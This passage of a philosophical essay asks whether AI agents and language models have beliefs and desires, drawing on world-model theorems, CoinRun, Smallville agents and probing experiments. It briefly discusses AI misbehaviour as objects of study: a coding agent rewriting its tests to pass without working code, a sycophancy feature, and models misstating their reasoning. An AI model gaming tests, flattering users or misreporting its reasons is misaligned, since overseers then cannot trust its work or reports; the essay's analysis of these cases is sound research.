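| Zhou and colleagues | Positions of objects, in one group of tasks | 38% |
| *ΔWAM* | The seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 22 kinds of disturbance | 62.7% |

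All of these results come from simulations, so they don't measure how often robots fail in factories. A robot on a production line may never encounter most of these disturbances, because its owners can keep the lighting and the positions of parts constant. But a good record on the line would then be no evidence that the robot could cope if conditions varied.

### What success across many conditions implies

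Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent can't do well across a wide enough range of conditions without a model of how its surroundings work. They make four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its score, but not the surroundings on which the score also depends.
- The best decision is different in different conditions.
- The agent knows what has changed.
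- It has low regret after every "local" change, which alters one factor without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes.

Except in some finely balanced cases, an observer can therefore work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers the factors that affect the score and specifies which ones influence which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact if the agent always decides optimally, and for small amounts of regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret. The agent is assumed to know what has changed, which only makes its task easier, so an agent without this help would need at least as much knowledge.

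An invented example shows how decisions can reveal a model. A robot has to decide whether to press the next ring without being able to inspect it. Pressing a sound ring scores 1, pressing a cracked one scores −1, and leaving it alone scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that a ring stays sound in a cold storeroom. An engineer tells the robot that, with probability *q*, the next ring comes from a storeroom she has chilled, and that otherwise she has substituted a cracked ring. The ring is then sound with probability *qp*, so the expected score for pressing is

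*qp* − (1 − *qp*) = 2*qp* − 1.

The robot should press only if *qp* is greater than ½. The engineer gradually raises *q*. If the robot starts pressing when *q* reaches 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8. If she warms the storeroom instead and the robot starts pressing at about 0.526, the probability for warm rings is 0.95. From the robot's choices, she can work out that cold cracks some of the rings, and how many. A robot with some regret might switch at slightly the wrong values of *q*, making these estimates slightly wrong too.

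The method works only if conditions change. If the storeroom is always cold and nobody substitutes any rings, the robot should press every time, whether 60% or 99% of the rings are sound. A lever that pressed every ring would have no regret in that setting. Competence at one task in one fixed setting therefore doesn't imply a causal model. But if we know that always pressing is the best policy, we can still infer that at least half of the rings are sound.

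Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out how much an observer can learn in such cases in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider surroundings with *n* possible states and an agent with *m* possible actions in each. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are *mⁿ* policies. If the observer doesn't know what the actions do at first, each policy is equally likely to be the best one for a given reward, so learning which is best provides *n* log *m* bits of information. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits, whereas a full description of the surroundings would take 12 separate probabilities.

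### Many goals in one setting

A year after the first theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for an agent whose goals vary while the laws governing its surroundings stay fixed. They assume that the surroundings have finitely many states and that the agent can see which state holds and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that, for any goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability that any given action will lead from one state to another.

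The observer does this by offering the agent a kind of bet. Imagine that pressing seats a gasket with a probability of 0.8, and that the agent has to press ten times. It can succeed by seating at most *r* gaskets or by seating more than *r*, and its actions show which of these it is aiming for. If *r* is 7, it should aim for more than 7, which has a probability of about 68%. If *r* is 8, it should aim for at most 8, which has a probability of about 62%. An ideal agent therefore switches at 8, and the observer can infer that a press works between about 74% and 84% of the time. Longer tasks narrow the range. If *P* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees an error no greater than

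√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When *P* is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.19 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps.

Real agents are unlikely to meet the condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the result that requires only low average regret.

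Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no such model, even to achieve them perfectly. It has to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely that action is to work. The original factory robot is close to this case. The improved robot, which uses the same information to assemble, pack or scrap parts, is closer to the agents in the main theorem. It could work on a belt that never changed, which fits the earlier conclusion that belief requires the ability to use information for different ends, whether or not the surroundings vary.

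### Whether a world model is a set of beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an AI's belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from its internal model, so a world model contains beliefs by definition. But they use "model" to mean a mathematical description that fits the AI's decisions, and they make no claim about how the AI works. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan, and doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

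This caution is justified because the theorems apply to anything that behaves in the right way, including a robot version of Block's lookup machine, since an observer could extract a world model from its list by asking enough questions. The theorems therefore can't settle whether such a machine has beliefs.

The models also can't include the belief that there is a gasket on the belt, because they cover what would happen if the agent pressed, and this belief is about what is there now. In the 2025 theorem, the agent can see what is there. Nayebi comes closer to ordinary belief by considering agents that see only part of their surroundings. Such an agent can't do well on suitable tests unless its memory distinguishes between pasts that make different outcomes likely. For example, a robot whose camera is further up the belt may need a record of whether the last ring was a gasket. But Nayebi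 points out that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. If every dark disc the robot meets is a gasket, the record could still represent either that the ring was a gasket or that it was a dark disc.

Another difference is that beliefs can be false, whereas the theorems recover a model that is roughly true. Richens and colleagues mention a variant for an agent that does well according to its own model, however inaccurate. The same procedure then recovers that model, mistakes included, which is much more like discovering what someone believes. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which a sceptic about its beliefs would question.

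### False belief, different desire or neither

When an agent fails after a change, we can't tell from the failure alone what went wrong. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly what two treatments do for ordinary patients, and then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. Two models can make the same predictions for every ordinary patient and still lead to opposite treatments for these patients, so we can't tell from the AI's record which treatment it will choose. If it chooses badly, its model may be wrong. But that explanation assumes that it was trying to help the patients, and in CoinRun the agent's aim is also in doubt.

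A desire to go right explains more of the CoinRun agent's behaviour than a desire for the coin does, including why the agent carries on through the wall. If the agent wanted the coin and falsely believed it was at the end of the level, that would explain why it runs there, but not why it runs past a coin in plain view. One could add that it fails to recognise coins in unusual places, but then there would be little reason left to say that it wants coins. A desire to go right also partly meets Bennett's unity condition, since the agent's movements differ from level to level but all take it to the right.

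Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether such behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule without one. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

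Even so, theories of content may disagree about what the CoinRun agent wants. If a desire is for the effect that led training to keep it, as Papineau's rule implies, then the state that drives the agent to the right could be a desire for the coin, because going right earned a reward only when it led to the coin. The agent would then want coins but be very bad at getting them in new conditions. That is hard to believe of an agent that ignores every coin it passes, which is a reason to give present dispositions more weight.

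Some of the robots' failures suggest neither a false belief nor a different desire. A robot that picks up alphabet soup may have mistaken it for salad dressing, but no single mistake explains why it also grasps at empty space and carries on when the instruction is meaningless. A memorised movement explains all three behaviours.

Other failures look more like mistakes. Chen and colleagues sometimes gave the robots false readings of their own hand positions, which on average cut success to 39% of its normal rate. A robot that acted sensibly on a false reading would miss, so the fault could lie in its information rather than its aims. Success rates alone can't establish this. An experimenter would have to check whether the hand missed in the direction and by the distance expected from the false reading.

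In robots that plan with an explicit world model, one can look for false beliefs by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that even mild visual changes sharply reduced the success of most such planners. But on one task, prediction errors were about as large in many successful plans as in failed ones, so a failed plan is not good evidence that a false prediction caused the failure.

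An agent's behavior after a failure is often more revealing than the failure itself. An agent that wanted the coin but was wrong about the coin's location should turn back and look elsewhere when it finds nothing at the end of the level. The CoinRun agent instead kept going right when the wall was passable.

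## Whether language models have beliefs and desires by these standards

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model will usually give a fluent answer when asked what it wants, but that answer is part of the behaviour that needs explaining. A model might produce "I want to help you" because it has a state that plays the role of that desire, or only because such sentences often follow such questions.

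A language model is a neural network that takes text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network's many layers then revise these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. In "the river burst its bank", for example, the numbers for "bank" can change to reflect "river". A program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, then usually train it further on ratings of its answers.

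### Candidate beliefs and desires

A bare model has two kinds of state that might be beliefs. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from a particular text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares the weights to beliefs that people keep while asleep, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the activations to judgments they are making now.

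A language agent has more candidates for beliefs and desires than a language model alone, because its designers add files to the model and a program that uses them. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, the program records each agent's observations as English sentences. It has a language model rate their importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party.

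| | Bare language model | Language agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate belief | A pattern of activations, or the weights behind it | A sentence in the memory file |
| Its causes | The text so far and, earlier, the training text | Observations, and conclusions that the model draws from them |
| Its effects | The probabilities of the next tokens | Plans, and through them actions |
| Candidate desire | A state that favours some results over others, if there is one | A stored sentence that states a goal |

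### Theories that admit language agents

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires on most theories of what these are. On Stalnaker's theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner seems to have that disposition. The planner also meets Dennett's standard, since without the goal of a party, little would connect its many conversations. Fodor required states that can be true or false, have causal powers and mostly follow common-sense generalisations. The stored sentences meet all three conditions, so the agents have English as their language of thought.

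Two of the theories they consider are less favorable to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent without conscious experiences would be at most a borderline believer. On the other, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be true, so anything that cannot feel pleasure would have no desires.

Under functionalism, whether the agents have beliefs and desires depends on how the functional role of those states is specified. The agents would fill a role drawn from common sense more easily than one drawn from human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that dispositional theories are themselves versions of functionalism. A version that Putnam proposed in the 1960s, which identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine, doesn't settle the question.

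The simple wide account would count the Smallville agents as having beliefs and desires. A program describes the town to each agent, presumably from its own record of where everything is, so an agent that reads "the café is open" will hardly ever be wrong about the café. Smallville is in this respect as uniform as the gasket line. The account would therefore again have the awkward result that the agents' beliefs about cafés have cleaner contents than people's beliefs about real ones.

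A more basic difficulty is that a stored sentence has no effect until the language model processes it. A diary doesn't believe the sentences written in it, and how "the bank is closed" affects an agent's plan depends on how the model handles the word "bank". The file can help fill the role, as a notebook might for a person, but the rest of the role depends on states inside the model. *AI Wellbeing* expresses more doubt about language models on their own, because their desires may not be stable enough for them to count as agents.

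### Belief-like states

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. One response is to define a less demanding notion, as Chalmers does with "generalized propositional attitudes". These are states that represent things or set goals, whether or not the system has a mind, so even a thermostat can have them. He wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems that would list an AI's attitudes as they occur, such as the goal of winning a chess game and the judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win it.

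Chalmers's later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems people converse with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Chalmers emphasises that a system needs very little to have such states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes a passage in which Chalmers attributes them to a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment.

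Notions like quasi-belief are useful to an engineer who needs to predict a system and doesn't care what to call its states. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, similarly think that little in their ethical arguments would change if AI had only "belief-like states". But these notions don't distinguish a believer from a simple device. The factory robot would probably have a quasi-belief about gaskets, and Block's lookup machine would have a great many quasi-beliefs. Chalmers would accept this, since he doesn't offer quasi-belief as a theory of belief.

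### Text as an environment and as a channel

If a language model's environment is text, that environment is as uniform as possible. The token "gasket" reaches the network only when the text contains it. A state that registers the token does so more reliably than any camera registers a gasket, but on the simple wide account, the state would then be about a word rather than a gasket.

If text is instead a channel to the wider world, the environment is far from uniform. The sentence "there is a gasket on the belt" might come from a foreman's report, a novel, a translation exercise or a philosopher's example. The effects of a model's outputs vary too. "Delete the folder" is harmless in a story, but it removes files if a program passes it to a computer as a command. A coding agent's environment is somewhere in between, because its commands usually have the same effects each time and its test results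 nearly always come from the program it is testing.

Chalmers finds it hard to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks the model can at least represent the structure of things outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the causal links needed for this can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes states in the model. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

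People rely on borrowed links too, as Papineau did for his belief about Lima. But he had seen other cities, and a model trained only on text has no such experience to start from. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to imitate one of them, but Bender and Koller think it would not understand a description of a new catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they reply that a sufficiently capable one could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

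There is some evidence that networks can model what produces their training data. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Shai and colleagues in the version of their paper published in 2026. The experiments trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes, and the arrangement of the networks' internal states matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. This fits the theorems that connect good performance with world models, although the artificial processes are much simpler than whatever leads people to write what they do. Many current models also process images, so the octopus in the thought experiment, which learns only from text, is a poor comparison for them.

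*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models lack the intentions that meaningful speech requires, and that they can't make up for this by deferring to human speakers. But a system could have beliefs even if its words meant nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein note that someone who reads a French sentence aloud without understanding it still has beliefs.

On a narrow account, it makes no difference that a language model's links to the world are borrowed from people, because the functional role begins with the input tokens. On a wide account, borrowed links are acceptable if causal chains may run through other people's minds. Such chains must be allowed, because otherwise nobody today could have beliefs about ancient Rome.

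### What training selects

On a selected-function account, whether a language model has beliefs and desires depends largely on what training kept its states for. Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a kind of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Weight adjustments, unlike mutations, are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't affect whether the results have functions.

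This argument gives a model's states functions, but the functions may concern what people write and not what is true. Suppose that 70% of the training passages that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, with nothing earlier in the text to indicate which is coming. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives Canberra a probability of *q* and Sydney the rest, its average penalty is

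−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.99 would be closer to the truth, but its average penalty would be about 1.39.

Real passages contain clues to the kind of writer who produced them. If atlases give Australia's capital as Canberra and careless posts give it as Sydney, a model can predict both by combining a state that tracks the capital with a state that tracks the kind of writer. This is efficient for the same reason that the improved robot benefits from separate states for parts and orders. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text.

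Even then, the first state could represent either that Canberra is the capital or that careful writers say so. Millikan could argue that it represents the fact itself, because careful writers say Canberra is the capital only because it is. But the state would have reduced errors just as much if all the careful writers had been wrong. Later training on ratings favours truth more directly, as Chalmers observes, though raters can reward only what they take to be true. Here too, a state's selected function is unclear because two things nearly always occur together in training.

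### Experiments on belief

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for a model's state to count as a belief. Such states should generally be true, cohere with one another, and guide what the model does in more than one setting.

The clearest evidence of accuracy comes from a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it no information about the board or the rules, but it learned to assign high probabilities to legal moves. They then trained probes, small programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

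A probe might succeed by computing the board from a record of the moves. To rule this out, the experimenters changed the activations that seemed to represent a square, for example so that they represented a white piece instead of a black one. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. In another test, they left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did equally well on those games.

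Othello is a uniform environment because a given list of moves always leads to the same position. The model's only task is to predict legal moves, not winning ones, so nothing in it resembles a desire to win. Its states are accurate and guide its output, but they have only that one use, whereas a person's belief about where a disc is could also help her to cheat or tidy up.

Experiments on general language models test whether a model uses the same information in different tasks. Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time and found a middle layer that was especially important for the answer. Researchers can alter that layer so that the model answers "Rome". According to Chalmers, the altered model also advises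 people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

But the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would also infer that Rome has the tower. Chalmers adds that this way of locating facts seems to depend on words more than concepts, since it handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The altered state therefore has several of the effects of a belief but lacks the coherence of one.

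In 2024, Feng and colleagues looked for whole propositions in a model's activations. One probe found names, another found countries, and a third determined which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is closer to reading a belief than finding a state for "Italy" alone, but the probes work only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance.

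Researchers still dispute whether language models have a general internal mark of truth. Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, argued that models distinguish true sentences from false ones internally. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the studies were flawed, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe the evidence as unsettled. A probe trained on obvious truths and falsehoods may detect anything that goes with truth in those examples, such as what most people would say. Researchers could separate the two only by using sentences on which truth and common opinion differ. These experiments date from before 2025 and used models much weaker than the best current ones, so the results, especially the failures, may not hold for newer models.

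Beliefs should also change in response to evidence. Grace Helton argues that believing something requires being able to give it up when the evidence against it is strong. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything stored there would fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models adjust to corrections and examples within a conversation. The model's temporary states during the conversation could then be beliefs, even if what is stored in its weights is not. This would make the model like the improved robot during a single shift, able to change its record from "gasket" to "washer" but starting again the next day.

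### Experiments on desire

Desires are harder to find inside a model. To train a probe for a fact, researchers need examples in which they know whether the fact holds, and Chalmers points out that they have no such independent information about a model's goals. Other methods find concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, one of which was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Another feature was active when the model was sycophantic. But people can flatter without having flattery as a goal, so that feature might correspond to a trait rather than a desire.

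A model's own account of its reasons is also weak evidence. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when models write out their reasoning before answering, they often misstate the reasons for their answer.

The behavior of agents is therefore the best evidence for desires. Coding agents break a task into parts, write and run programs, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and plans. It meets Bennett's unity condition better than anything the factory robot does, because the only thing its many different actions have in common is that they would help to complete the task. Unlike the CoinRun agent, a coding agent also changes its approach when it fails.

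Goldstein and Levinstein still regard the question as open, for three reasons. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two reasons are not very persuasive. The improved robot also gets its orders from the foreman, and an employee can want to finish a task that someone else chose. A desire can last only an hour, and the Smallville agents keep their memories from day to day.

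The possibility of a patchwork is more serious, because small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in behaviour. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a single stable desire, such as the desire to please the user, explains both. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone, so to support the second reply, researchers would have to vary what would please the user while keeping the rest of the task the same. A similar test could show whether a coding agent wants to pass its tests or to produce a working program. Both goals usually lead to the same behaviour, but an agent that can rewrite the tests can pass them without producing a working program.

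Chalmers treats unstable answers to factual questions in a similar way. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, it probably has a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it may have only what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between belief, as people sometimes do.

### Role play

Congdon objects that a model told to play a villain will immediately reverse its apparent beliefs and desires. He prefers to think of the model as predicting what a character would say. An actor can say she wants to flood the town without wanting to.

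This objection is stronger against desires than against beliefs. A convincing villain who wants to flood the town and an engineer who wants to protect it both have to know where the dam is. A model can use the same information about the dam to play both characters. Mostly the goal changes, as it does when the foreman tells the improved robot to scrap gaskets instead of fitting them. Even if the villain lies about the dam, the lie will work better if something in the model tracks where the dam really is.

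Perhaps the character, rather than the model, has the desire. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's objection that several copies of a model may take turns producing one character's side of a conversation, so no single thing has the character's mind. Chalmers instead ties these quasi-agents to the thread of the conversation, which each copy receives from the one before. A functionalist can accept this handover between copies, because a role doesn't have to stay in one piece of hardware. That leaves open whether the thread carries enough from one step to the next.

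*AI Wellbeing* suggests a condition under which some characters would not have beliefs. A marionette has no beliefs, however complicated its behaviour, because any explanation of what it does involves the puppeteer's thoughts about what it should do. The same is true of a novelist's characters. But the condition implies that a villain played by a language model has no beliefs only if the model, like the puppeteer, has thoughts about what the villain should say, in which case the model has a mind.

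On a narrow account, the villain's goal of causing a flood could be a desire as long as it combines with the right beliefs to produce output. On the simple wide account, a villain in an ordinary chat doesn't want a flood, because its words don't regularly cause floods, but an agent with control of the dam might. On a selected-function account, the function of the state behind the performance depends on what training rewarded. If raters liked convincing villains, that state's function would be to please raters, and the flood would be only part of the role.

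### Similar behaviour from a different organisation

Models may also produce familiar behaviour in unfamiliar ways. Some researchers have suggested that the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of separate rules rather than a few general principles. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for critics' arguments based on the failure of humanlike behaviour to carry over to new cases. If the rules fail in unusual positions, we have good reason to doubt that the model understands the game. If they keep working, the number of rules alone seems less important, since common sense sets no limit on how many rules a believer may use.

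Researchers can sometimes find out which kind of process a network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first it memorised the examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and did well on both. It placed the numbers on a circle and added them by moving around it. The network gave the same answers to the original examples at both stages, but Block's objection to the lookup machine applies only to the earlier one.

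The later network still doesn't add as children do. This is no obstacle to its having beliefs on a narrow or wide account that takes its roles from common sense, because common sense doesn't specify a method. It may be an obstacle on an account that takes its roles from human psychology. A selected-function account depends on why training kept the method, and training kept this one because it gave the right sums. Anyone who thinks the unusual method matters more than this has to explain why Block's Martians, whose minds also work on different principles, could still want to see a film.
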